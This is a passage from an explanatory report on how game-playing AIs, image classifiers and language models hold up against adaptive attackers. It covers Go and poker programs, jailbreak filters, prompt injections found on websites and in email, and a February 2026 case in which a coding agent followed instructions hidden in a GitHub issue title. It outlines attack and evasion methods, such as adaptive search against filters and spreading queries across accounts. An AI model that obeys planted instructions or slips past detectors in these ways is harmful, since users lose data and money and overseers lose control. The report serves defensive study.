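where T is any permitted way of training an attacker that uses no more computation per move than π does. Dividing by the cost of training π gives a relative figure. Nobody can try every T, so each successful attack gives only an upper limit on C_p(π). At the 50% level, the atari adversary puts the final defender's relative robustness at no more than 5% when it uses 512 visits. At 4,096 visits, the best available limit is 26%, from the ninth attacker.

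These percentages depend on what the researchers count. The ninth attacker's 26% includes the original adversary and all nine rounds of attack. Its own round took 1,005 GPU-days, or about 4% of the defender's total. A percentage can also be high because the defender was trained with little computation. Tseng and colleagues trained one program of their own for only 563 GPU-days, and the attacker that beat it had used 467% as much computation. That figure makes the program look more robust than it is, because most of the attacker's computation had gone into the original adversary and the fine-tuning took only 409 GPU-days.

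Tseng and colleagues consider an attacker who can query the network but not read its weights, because anyone with the weights can copy the program and win half the games against it without training. KataGo's weights, however, are public.

The third definition, inference-compute robustness, measures how quickly a program's win rate against an attacker improves as the program searches more. As a baseline, Tseng and colleagues measured how much extra search the program needs to beat a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search. The gift and atari attacks quickly become less effective as search increases, so the repaired programs do fairly well against them. Against the strongest cyclic attackers, the repaired programs need more search than they need to beat copies of themselves.

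### Cheap repairs and expensive searches

An attack seems to take little compute compared with building KataGo, but a lot compared with repairing it. Over the nine rounds, training the defenders took 282 GPU-days and training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Repairs took as little as eight GPU-days. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute compared with finding it.

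Each round took an average of about 570 GPU-days of attack and 31 of repair, but this doesn't give the defender an 18-to-1 advantage, because someone has to find an attack before anyone can repair the flaw. Wu needed compute only for the repairs because the researchers told him about their attacks. A developer whose attackers keep their methods secret would also have to search for attacks, or wait until its program loses to them.

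The total work a defender must do also depends on how many variations of the attack remain, and nine rounds of retraining did not exhaust them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully. For that to be practical, researchers would need ways to produce varied attackers with much less compute.

### A different kind of network

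The earlier repairs changed only the training data. Tseng and colleagues also changed the network itself. Wu had blamed KataGo's convolutional layers for its trouble with rings, and they used a vision transformer, in which any part of the board can exchange information with any other part in a single layer.

Their 16-layer vision transformer learned Go entirely by playing itself and finished training in January 2024. They estimate that it plays slightly below the best human level at 32,768 visits and slightly above it at 65,536. It won two of three games against professionals.

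The new design did not remove the weakness. Without further training, the original adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, and a fine-tuned version won 78% at 65,536 visits. The transformer even misjudged a ring on an 11-by-11 board, where information has less distance to travel. With 512 visits, it gave White a 79.9% chance of winning a position that Black should win. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate of White's chances fell to 1.7%.

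Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause, though they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. They also mention another group's hybrid of a convolutional network and a transformer, which handled cyclic positions better than a similar convolutional network but still got some wrong. They now mainly suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself has little incentive to explore strange positions. They did not test this by training a strong program without self-play.

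One of the professional games shows that a repair can also last. Ryan Li beat the transformer with the Flying Dagger, an opening in which KataGo was once weak. Wu had fixed that weakness by adding positions from the opening to KataGo's training. The transformer was trained without those positions and seems to have developed the same weakness. Li lost their next game after agreeing to avoid the opening.

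### Why more examples are not enough

The Flying Dagger, though complicated, is a particular sequence in a corner of the board, while a ring can form in many places and shapes. In *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, a Go Magic interview from after the attacks, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong, but he considers the problem "still unsolved" from a research point of view.

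He attributes this to the number of combinations. When two groups race to capture each other, the result depends on how many liberties each has, how many they share, the size of any eyes, and whether either side can start a ko, a fight in which players take turns recapturing a stone. Three or four groups may be involved. Just six such features with five possibilities each would make 15,625 combinations, and a network that judged 99% of them correctly would still get about 156 wrong. An attacker needs only one of these, if it can steer the game there.

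Wu contrasts this with how people learn. Human players can also find rings confusing at first, but they usually understand the idea after a few examples and can apply it to new shapes. A neural network seems to need many examples of each variation.

A commenter in the 2023 discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* had predicted a different failure. The program would learn to avoid rings in one corner, the adversary would move to another, the program would forget the first corner while learning about the second, and this would repeat indefinitely. In the nine-round experiment, the attackers did vary the size and position of their rings, but the defenders kept beating the earlier attackers, probably because their training data still included games from every previous round. They lost to new attackers because what they had learned about old rings did not carry over well enough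 to new ones.

### Successive releases

In all these experiments, the attacker trained against frozen copies. Even in the nine-round series, the two sides took turns, and neither changed while the other was learning. The results therefore apply when a developer releases an improved version and doesn't update it while attackers study it. They don't show what would happen if the defender kept learning during the attack, which Tseng and colleagues leave to future work.

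The continuous adversary came closest to facing a defender that changed over time. It trained against a series of KataGo networks released between August and December 2023, then beat a December network it had not trained against. It also did well against the later 18-block networks, but its win rate fell quickly once Wu added its positions to the training data. Earlier changes to KataGo's weights, which were not aimed at this attack, had not stopped it.

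How long a repair lasts also depends on the attacker's resources. The big adversary's 293 GPU-days of fine-tuning would take about six days on 50 GPUs. If each repair took a developer three months, the time Wu had between February and May 2024, an attacker with 50 GPUs could spend most of that time using a working attack.

KataGo has improved a great deal since then. It added stronger networks in March and April 2026, and its May release, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), included experimental code for training transformers. Transformer networks followed, and AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports in *Transformers are here* that these networks make fewer errors in complicated fights.

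Nobody has published results from training an attacker against any KataGo network of 2025 or 2026, so nobody has shown whether the cyclic weakness survives in them. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), Shin Jinseo won the deciding game of his July 2026 handicap match by avoiding fights and securing territory, so the match doesn't help answer this question.

The newer networks' greater strength at Go is not much evidence for or against their robustness. Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer became both better at Go and more vulnerable to the original adversary as it trained.

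## What does a defender gain by learning during the contest?

In the Go experiments, neither side changed while the other was learning. A poker match in January 2017 was closer to a real contest. For 20 days, four professionals studied the program Libratus every night and changed how they played against it, while Libratus computed fixes to its own strategy.

### How Libratus chose what to repair

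In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2018) describe three parts of their program, Libratus. Before the match, Libratus computed a "blueprint", a strategy for a simplified version of no-limit hold'em with only some of the possible bet sizes. From the third betting round, and sometimes earlier, it computed a more detailed strategy during the hand, with a response to the opponent's exact bet. In the first two rounds, it normally followed the blueprint and treated a bet size the blueprint lacked as the nearest one it included.

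Lisý and Bowling had shown that such rounding can lead to large losses. The blueprint included many bet sizes in the early rounds, so most errors were small, but four specialists playing 120,000 hands might find the larger ones.

The third part, the self-improver, used the professionals' bets to find these gaps. Each day, it chose three first-round bet sizes based on how often the four players together had used them and how far each was from the nearest size in the blueprint. A supercomputer calculated overnight how to play after each of them, and in the morning Libratus added the answers that had become accurate enough. Brown and Sandholm set the number at three because their hardware could typically fix that many in 24 hours.

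In Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, Sandholm described the self-improver as patching the holes that the professionals had found and exploited. But according to the paper, it chose which bets to address by how common and how unfamiliar they were, and the paper does not mention how much those bets had won. The self-improver could therefore repair a gap before anyone knew whether it was costing money.

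Libratus made little attempt to exploit the professionals' mistakes. Brown and Sandholm explain that a program that departs from equilibrium to exploit one opponent becomes exploitable, while their repairs to Libratus work against any opponent.

### What the professionals tried

The players, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, shared $200,000 in prize money, most of it divided according to their results. The university gave them records of the hands, which they searched every night for weaknesses in Libratus. By the end of the sixth day they had cut its lead to $50,000 in virtual money, according to Engadget's *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017).

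That night they decided to reraise every hand, which they would never do online. Les said they had reason to think a reraise of a particular size would work well against Libratus. The plan failed badly, although Les and Kim thought they had also been unlucky. The players didn't have the software that normally shows them an opponent's statistics, so McAulay couldn't tell whether Libratus was folding less often or he was imagining it.

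Libratus finished $1,766,250 ahead, or 147 milli-big-blinds per hand, and beat each player individually. If we treat the hands as independent, the chance of such a result between equal players is about 0.0002.

Brown and Sandholm tested the real-time calculations separately but give no comparable figure for the self-improver, so it is harder to say how much the overnight repairs contributed. The raw blueprint lost to Baby Tartanian8, the strongest earlier program, by 8 ± 15 mBB/h, while Libratus with real-time calculation won by 63 ± 28 mBB/h. In a small version of poker, calculating a response to unfamiliar bets instead of rounding them cut exploitability from 1,465 to 119 mBB/h.

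The timing of the wins is rough evidence that Libratus improved during the match. If the hands were spread evenly over the 20 days, Libratus won about 14 mBB/h in the first six days and 204 in the rest. The reported significance level implies a standard deviation of about 14 big blinds per hand, so the difference between the two periods is a little over two standard errors. But day six was a high point for the professionals, and choosing it afterwards as the dividing line exaggerates the change. The professionals' failed experiment and growing tiredness could also explain some of the change.

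### What a no-regret learner can guarantee

Mathematicians can say more about simpler learners. Suppose a player chooses among N actions in each of T rounds. The player's regret is the total that the best single action would have earned against the same opposing moves, minus what the player earned. A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round shrinks toward zero whatever the opponent does.

The best-known example is Hedge, also called multiplicative weights. It gives action i the weight

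w_i = exp(η · G_i),

where G_i is the total that action i would have earned so far and η sets the speed of learning. It then picks each action with a probability proportional to its weight. For payoffs between 0 and 1, *Periodicity in Hedge-myopic system and an asymmetric NE-solving paradigm* (2024) gives the bound

regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The proof follows the sum of the weights, W. This sum starts at N and is always at least the weight of the best action, so over the whole contest ln W rises by at least η·G_best − ln N. In each round, ln W can rise by at most η times the learner's expected payoff, plus η²/8. Adding up the rounds gives

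η·G_best − ln N ≤ η·G_learner + η²T/8,

and dividing by η gives the bound.

A small η makes Hedge slow to learn, and a large one makes it overreact to recent results. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives

regret ≤ √((T/2) · ln N).

With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, this is √(5,000 × 2.303) ≈ 107 in total, or 0.011 per round.

In a zero-sum game, the bound also limits what an attacker can gain. Whatever the attacker does, the attacker's moves over the T rounds make up some mix of actions. At least one of the learner's actions earns the game value v\* or more against that mix, and the learner does nearly as well as the best of them:

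average payoff ≥ v\* − regret/T.

An attacker who knows the algorithm and adapts every round can therefore gain, on average, at most 0.011 more per round than it could against a perfect defender.

The limit rises to about 0.023 if the defender wants 95% confidence, because Hedge's random choices may be unlucky. The limit is about 0.022, on average, if the defender doesn't know how long the contest will last. Both figures follow from formulas in Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games*.

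The frozen rock-paper-scissors player who chose rock half the time would lose an average of 2,500 points in 10,000 rounds against an attacker who always played paper. A Hedge player would lose at most about 148 on average to any attacker. (The bound doubles here because payoffs run from −1 to 1.)

In rock-paper-scissors, a frozen player who picks each move with equal probability loses nothing on average, so it does not need to learn to protect itself. Learning during the contest protects a defender who could not work out the perfect strategy beforehand. It also helps against weak opponents. If the opponent always plays rock, Hedge soon switches to paper, and its expected total over 10,000 rounds is at least 9,852 points.

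Freund and Schapire's *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* notes that bounds of this kind hold for any opponent and a contest of any length. With 10 actions, though, the bound over 100 rounds is 0.107 per round, ten times the bound over 10,000 rounds.

### When the guarantee fails

After every round, Hedge requires the payoff that each available action would have had. Other no-regret algorithms require only the payoff of the action taken, but they learn more slowly, and no algorithm of either kind can learn from an attack that goes undetected.

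Suppose a developer can use either of two filters. Filter A lets 10% of attacks through, and the developer discovers all of those. Filter B lets 50% through, but the developer discovers only one in ten of those. In the developer's records, A fails 10% of the time and B only 5%, so Hedge will settle on B. Its regret, calculated from those records, will look low even though B lets through five times as many attacks as A.

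The guarantee also helps little when a single failure is intolerable. If the worst loss in a round is M instead of 1, the bound becomes M times as large. In the example with 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound allows the defender to lose the equivalent of 107 worst-case failures more than the best single action would have lost.

The bound is tighter if the developer knows that one action never fails, but it still allows a loss of M ln N, or about 2.3 times the loss from the worst failure. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* shows that in some games no algorithm can avoid a loss of this order. The learner has to find out which action is safe, and it may do so by incurring the failures it was supposed to prevent.

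Regret also compares the learner only with the actions it already has. If ten filters each stop the same 40% of attacks, a perfect learner still lets 60% through. Libratus's self-improver added new responses, which Hedge can't do.

Low regret can mislead even when the records are complete. Regret is the gap between what the learner earned and what the best single action would have earned against the attacks that actually happened. As the textbook points out, an opponent who reacts to the learner might have attacked differently if the learner had used that action throughout. In a zero-sum game the limit on losses still holds, but regret doesn't show how well that action would have done against such an opponent.

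### Teaching the defender the wrong lesson

Attackers and developers are rarely in a strictly zero-sum game. A spammer's profit doesn't equal an email provider's loss, and the provider also has to serve honest users. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that in such games an opponent can sometimes steer a learner into a bad choice.

In their example, the attacker chooses a row and the learner chooses a column. Each cell lists the attacker's payoff, then the learner's. ε is a small positive number.

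| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

If the attacker commits to a fixed mix and the learner makes the best reply, the attacker can't average more than 0. If the attacker plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, and the attacker loses 2 per round.

The attacker can do better by switching moves partway through the contest. For the first half, the attacker plays Top. The learner settles on Left, which has the best record, and the attacker earns about zero. The attacker then switches to Bottom. Left starts losing a point per round, and its small advantage soon disappears.

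The learner should now choose Middle, which earns 1 per round against Bottom. But Middle lost 1 per round in the first half, so its total doesn't return to zero until the end. Right has a total of zero, so the learner plays Right for nearly all of the second half. The attacker earns 2 per round in that half and about 1 per round overall.

The learner has almost no regret, because no single column would have earned more than about zero over the whole contest. The trick works against Hedge and any other "mean-based" algorithm, meaning one that nearly always plays the action with the best total so far.

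Deng and colleagues also identify a remedy, the no-swap-regret learner. For each action, this learner checks whether another action would have been better in the rounds in which it played that one. In the example, the check would show that Middle beat Right by a point in nearly every round in which the learner played Right. Against such a learner, the attacker can earn hardly more than it would have by committing to a fixed mix. A known method turns an ordinary no-regret algorithm into a no-swap-regret one.

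### Training both sides before deployment

A defender can also do this learning before the contest. It runs Hedge against a training opponent that plays the best response to the defender's current mix in every round. After T rounds, the defender averages all its mixes and freezes the result. The exploitability of this average is at most regret/T, which is at most 0.011 per round with 10 actions and 10,000 rounds of training.

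This is because any fixed attack does as well against the average of the defender's mixes as it does, on average, against the separate mixes. In each round, the training opponent did at least as well as that attack would have, and the regret bound limits how much that opponent gained. *Prediction Learning and Games* uses this argument to prove von Neumann's theorem.

The defender should freeze its average mix rather than its last one. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that faces best responses may keep shifting between moves, so its mix at any moment can be much easier to beat than its average.

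Libratus built its blueprint in a related way. Two copies played simulated hands against each other, and each recorded its regret for the actions it had not chosen, meaning how much better they would have done. Each copy then chose actions with more regret more often. As the average regret fell, the average strategy improved. Libratus did most of its learning before the match, over about 15 million hours of computing time.

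Developers who train neural networks against each other have no such guarantee. The training opponent may not find the best response, and developers usually deploy the latest network instead of an average of all of them. In Go, nine rounds of alternating training produced a defender that beat the attackers it had trained against but still lost to a new one.

More varied training opponents might help. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker program against its strongest earlier versions, a broader collection of its past versions, and a set of deliberately weak players, such as one that nearly always raises. The past versions could remember earlier hands, so the program practised against opponents that adapted to it.

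### Adapting with fixed weights

AlphaExploitem's weights don't change during a match. The program receives a record of every earlier hand against the same opponent, and a transformer summarises it before each decision. To test how much the record helps, Murgoci and colleagues hid it from the trained program.

The table gives AlphaExploitem's average winnings in big blinds per hand. Kuhn poker is even smaller than Leduc poker, and results in either cannot be compared with results in Texas hold'em.

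| Game and opponents | With earlier hands | Earlier hands hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc, opponents used in training | 1.10 | 0.54 |
| Leduc, new opponents | 1.16 | 0.52 |
| Kuhn, opponents used in training | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Kuhn, new opponents | 0.10 | 0.03 |

In Leduc, memory roughly doubled the program's winnings, and it helped as much against new opponents as against familiar ones. The gain seems to be real, because a separate program that had never used a record won about 0.5, close to what the first program won with its record hidden. Hiding the record therefore probably didn't make the first program play unusually badly, even though it had trained with one.

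These results show that a program with fixed weights can learn to exploit weak players during a match. They provide little evidence about defence. Nearly all the test opponents followed fixed strategies, and the one listed exception switched between two styles every 50 hands. Murgoci and colleagues acknowledge that they report no measurements for opponents that change. They also did not train an attacker to beat the program.

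An opponent could try Deng and colleagues' trick by raising constantly for a hundred hands until the program adjusted, then exploiting the adjustment. Libratus was less vulnerable to this because it avoided adjusting to individual players.

### Detectors that remember queries

Some defences for image classifiers leave the model unchanged but record the images users submit. They target attackers who submit an image, see the answer, change a few pixels and try again, often thousands of times. The images in such a series look very similar.

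In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed storing each user's recent queries. A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers, so that similar-looking images are close together. The detector measures the average distance from a new query to its nearest neighbours in that user's history, and flags the query if that average is too small. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the training images if someone sent them in random order.

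A detector that responds to an attacker's practice attempts solves part of the feedback problem, because it can respond without detecting a successful attack. It can't help if the attacker practises on a copy of the model elsewhere and submits only the finished image.

Attackers can also spread their queries over many accounts. According to *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), the detector compares each query with its 50 nearest neighbours and bans the account when it finds an attack. If each account lasts about 50 similar queries, a 10,000-query attack takes about 200 accounts. The paper describes fake accounts as so cheap that attackers can trivially break this defence.

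*Blacklight* (2020) reports that the original detector is also weak because it clears its memory after each detection. It therefore catches only a small share of the queries in an attack, and a persistent attacker can continue. The paper's proposed defence, also called Blacklight, keeps one record for all users, so an attacker can't hide similar queries by spreading them across accounts. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that this defence reduced the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%.

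That zero came from attacks designed without Blacklight in mind or from attackers who had not yet found a way around it. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that other known attacks get past it. A detector's memory grows with every query, but its rule for judging similarity stays fixed, so an attacker can study that rule like any frozen model.

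Making attacks take more effort may still be worthwhile. A related defence against model stealing forced attackers to create as many as 65 accounts to copy a single model through queries.

### Responding to new jailbreaks

A language model developer can wait for a new jailbreak to appear and then quickly train a filter to block it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng and colleagues (2024) studied how well this works when the developer has seen only a few examples. They used "jailbreak proliferation", generating many more jailbreaks similar to the observed ones so that the filter had enough to learn from.

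The best-supported method was fine-tuning a guard model that screens requests. The fine-tuned guard substantially reduced the success rate of both jailbreaks like those it had seen and unfamiliar ones, but it refused modestly more harmless requests. Proliferation was important for stopping the unfamiliar jailbreaks.

This is better evidence than a test on old attacks alone, since a filter that had only memorised its examples would have failed on attacks outside that set. But an attack that is new to a filter is easier to stop than one designed to beat it. Le and colleagues tested their learning defence against an attacker that revised its prompts, and continued learning helped only modestly. Peng and colleagues add that rapid response depends on detecting jailbreaks in real time.

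### Attacking the update itself

A defender that learns from attackers lets them influence what it learns. They may try to waste its effort, teach it something false or provoke it into blocking honest users.

Libratus's design limited the first two risks. The professionals couldn't easily have made it learn a wrong answer, because their bets determined only which situations it analyzed, and it computed the answers itself by playing both sides. They could still have used three odd bet sizes as decoys to keep the supercomputer busy while they exploited a fourth.

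One kind of repair still carried some risk, because if Libratus calculated a response by assuming that opponents would always choose the new bet size, they might gain by choosing it only with certain cards. Libratus therefore either included a second, standard bet size in the calculation or used the riskier response only against an opponent who chose the new size most of the time.

A filter trained directly on users' requests is less protected from manipulation. Someone could submit harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks, and if the developer labeled them as attacks, the filter would learn to refuse similar requests from everyone. Checking the examples by hand reduces this risk but slows the developer's response to new attacks.

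An attacker could exploit Blacklight's shared record in a similar way. Blacklight rejects images that closely resemble earlier ones, whoever sent them, so an attacker who can guess what another customer will submit could send near-copies first and get that customer's images rejected.

Honest users can trigger these defences too. Successive frames from a security camera, for example, look much like an attacker's series of slightly altered images. Even at Chen and colleagues' false-alarm rate of 0.1%, someone who sends 1,000 ordinary images has a 63% chance of triggering at least one false alarm and being banned, if false alarms are independent.

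When attacks are rare, a small increase in refusals can also affect many more harmless requests than attacks. Suppose a service receives 10 million harmless requests and 1,000 jailbreak attempts a day. An update blocks 900 more of the attempts but also refuses another 0.1% of the harmless requests, or 10,000 a day. That is about 11 harmless requests refused for each additional attack blocked. If the developer makes 20 such updates in response to new jailbreaks and their effects add up, the service will refuse another 2% of harmless requests, or 200,000 a day.

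## Do test attack rates predict harm to deployed language models?

Whether a developer should refuse 200,000 harmless requests a day to block jailbreaks depends on how much harm those jailbreaks would do. To estimate that harm, the developer needs more than a red team's success rate. The developer also needs to know how often people attack the deployed service, how often those attacks succeed, and how much harm each success causes.

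Damage from jailbreaks is harder to count than damage from prompt injections. The attacker in a jailbreak is the user, whereas a prompt injection comes from an outsider who plants instructions for the model to read, usually with the user as the victim. Nasr and colleagues point out that jailbreaks mostly threaten the public, while prompt injections harm particular people, for example by leaking their private data or deleting their files. People whose data leaks may complain if they notice, but a user whose jailbreak works has no reason to report it.

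### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences of four kinds: extra instructions in the model's prompt, training on known attacks, separate filters, and secret checks such as MELON's hidden request. Most had attack success rates near zero in their designers' tests but above 90% in the new tests.

MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, had one of the largest increases in attack success. Its designers reported a 2% attack success rate on the stored attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. In the same setting, an automated attack that adapted to the defence succeeded 96% of the time.

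In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly generated candidate attacks, scored each one by how the target responded, and used the most promising to produce the next batch. In one version a language model suggested the revisions, and in another the researchers also retrained that model during the attack.

More than 500 people joined an online contest. On a subset of tests that allowed a comparison, they broke every scenario, while the automated search broke 69%. One successful participant was enough to break a scenario, so the 100% is a result for the whole group and doesn't show how a typical attacker would do.

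Some of the test conditions favored the attacker. Against the four filters, the automated search received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a commercial service could withhold. With these scores, it succeeded more than 90% of the time against three filters and 71% against the fourth. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers. If few real attackers are experts, a filter that experts can beat might prevent most harm.

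### How a fixed target ages

A model that stays the same after a test may still become easier to attack, because attackers get better tools. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured this effect by having language models attack one another. They removed the safety training from 22 open-weight models so that these would act as attackers, then tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The attackers used published methods that imitate human persuasion. They had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests, and a request counted as a success if any try worked.

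As a measure of capability, Panfilov and colleagues used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. If the attacker answers a share a of the questions correctly and the target a share t, the capability gap is

δ = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(t / (1 − t)).

The attack success rate p then roughly follows

ln(p / (1 − p)) = k·δ + b.

As δ increases, p rises along an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. p is close to 0 when the target is far more capable than the attacker, close to 1 when the attacker is far more capable, and changes fastest in between. The median curve had k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. On that curve, doubling the attacker's odds of answering a question correctly multiplies the odds of a successful attack by 2^1.73, or about 3.3.

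The table applies the median curve to a frozen target that answers 60% of the questions correctly.

| Attacker's score | Predicted attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 40% | 10% |
| 60% | 31% |
| 80% | 71% |
| 90% | 91% |

The target is the same in every row. A developer who measured 10% at release and never retested would be relying on an outdated figure. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting deployed systems whenever someone releases a substantially stronger open model. The last two rows are extrapolations, because the best attacker in the experiments scored only about 62%.

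The same curve predicts that an attacker who doesn't improve will do worse against newer models. Panfilov and colleagues forecast this for human red teamers, who they assumed would score 89.8%. A developer who keeps using the same red team could see success rates fall from one model to the next because the team has fallen behind the models, and wrongly credit the safeguards. Outside attackers with better tools might not have fallen behind.

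Safety training can make a model more resistant to attacks than its score predicts. Four early Llama models were much more resistant than predicted, and Panfilov and colleagues left them out when calculating the median. They suspect that the Llama 2 models were robust partly because they refused so many requests, including some harmless ones, and that the fourth model had been through adversarial training. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

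Other evidence suggests that a model's capability is a poor guide to its robustness. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks that people devised in a public contest. GPQA scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes differences in robustness mostly to how much effort companies put into their safeguards.

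This weakens the prediction that smarter models will be safer, but it doesn't contradict the finding that a stronger attacker does better against the same target. That finding is enough to conclude that a frozen model becomes more vulnerable over time.

NIST analysed a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but the reverse was not true. If a developer's newer models are more robust, attacks developed against them may therefore add to those that work on the older model still in service.

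The contestants broke all 13 models, but some far more often than others. They made about 19,000 attempts per model on average, so a model could count as broken whether it failed once or thousands of times.

### Ten minutes or seven hours

The time an expert needs to find an attack can show differences in robustness between models that have all been broken. The AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of malicious requests, in every system it has tested. It compared two models released six months apart on requests related to biological weapons and other biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes and the second in just over seven hours, about 40 times as long.

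The expert broke the first model so quickly by using a vulnerability that was already public. The second required a new jailbreak, so the seven hours measure how long it took to discover one. Later attackers who learn the method may need only minutes.

Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the institute describes progress as uneven. The same model could take much less time to break on requests unrelated to biology, and some recent systems still failed against basic jailbreaks that anyone could find. Open-weight models were especially hard to protect because developers can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, and users can cheaply train away the refusals or switch off any separate filters.

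Some companies pay outsiders to report attacks on their systems. The institute mentions that bounties for bypassing safeguards can help find attacks that are spreading online, and Google runs a reward program for vulnerabilities in its AI products. A bounty on a live service tests the filters and other protections around the model, which a laboratory test may leave out. The developer also learns how the attack works and can start fixing the weakness. But a successful report shows only that someone could break the system and preferred the reward to other uses of the method.

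### From a break to harm

Showing that someone can break a system is the first of four steps. The next is showing that people attack it in use, followed by showing that some of those attacks succeed and that the successes cause harm. Over a given period, the expected harm from one kind of attack is

H = N · s · h,

where N is the number of attempts, s is the share that succeed against the deployed system, and h is the average harm per success. A red team estimates s, but for its own attacks and under its own conditions. It learns nothing about N, and often little about h.

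For example, suppose attackers make 100,000 attempts on a popular email assistant and 500 on a little-known rival. If attacks succeed 2% of the time against the first and 60% against the second, the popular assistant will suffer 2,000 successful attacks, more than six times the rival's 300, despite its much better test result.

News reports from July 2026 gave evidence on the first two steps. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days. One target was Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. In the same month, Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. These websites show that someone is trying to steal money this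 way, but investigators would need to find a payment to show that an attempt worked.

### What people plant on websites

The web is a good place to look for attempted attacks because anyone can read the planted instructions. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive. They checked the matches and confirmed 12,075 prompt injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Results from two services that scan the internet for connected machines raised the total to 15,387.

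Very few of these resembled the attacks security researchers worry about most. Only 13 were meant to steal information. The largest group, 8,894 prompts, was meant to disrupt AI systems, nearly always by making them produce garbage. Many others were defensive. Website owners used 4,093 to protect personal information or copyrighted material and 3,096 to identify AI bots (some prompts had more than one purpose). Counting every prompt injection as an attack would therefore include prompts from site owners who object to automated copying.

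Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether the planted instructions worked by having 13 models summarise pages containing them, over 5,200 trials. Compliance was highest, at 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the input preserved more of the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

These rates are far below the 96% that Nasr and colleagues achieved against MetaSecAlign. The models and tasks were different, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of better attackers alone. But most of the website injections reused simple text, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of them, while Nasr and colleagues kept revising their attacks against one particular defence. A model could be highly vulnerable to an expert and still resist nearly all the injections planted on the web so far.

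Google reached a similar conclusion from its own scans, described in April 2026. Most of the injections were pranks or attempts to influence summaries or search results or to keep AI agents away. A few were meant to steal data or delete files, but Google saw little use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

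Both searches began with known phrases, so they were more likely to find crude attacks than careful ones. An instruction worded to get past a filter may also get past a researcher's search. Google's scan also missed most social media and any site that blocks the archive's crawler. The finding of low sophistication applies to the pages these methods can detect, but it may not hold for attacks designed to stay hidden.

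Researchers also disagree about how organised the attackers are. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint did find the same templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tools and not just isolated experiments. But website owners could also produce this pattern by pasting in instructions that someone else has published.

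Google expects more attacks because more capable agents are more valuable targets and attackers can use AI to reduce their own costs. Earlier agents often failed to carry out harmful actions reliably even when an injection worked, so attackers had little to gain. In the formula, a higher h can raise N. A success rate that caused little harm when agents could only summarise pages could therefore cause much more once they can make payments.

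Email attacks show how hard it can be to trace a loss to an AI system. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes fraudulent invoices for around $88,000 that Sublime Security observed in October 2026. The messages impersonated executives, pressed finance staff to pay quickly, and contained invisible instructions for any AI agent that read the email. If a company paid, investigators would have to find out whether the hidden text had influenced an agent or the ordinary fraud had fooled an employee.

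### An attack that worked

In February 2026, an attacker used prompt injection to help publish unauthorised software under the name of Cline, an AI coding assistant. Cline used an agent based on Anthropic's Claude to sort bug reports on GitHub. According to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), the attacker put instructions in the title of a report, and the agent followed them.

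After the injection, the attacker exploited a weakness in the project's automated build system to obtain the credentials for publishing new versions, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. On February 17, someone used one of those credentials to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, without the user's consent. Cline withdrew the version and cancelled the credential the same day.

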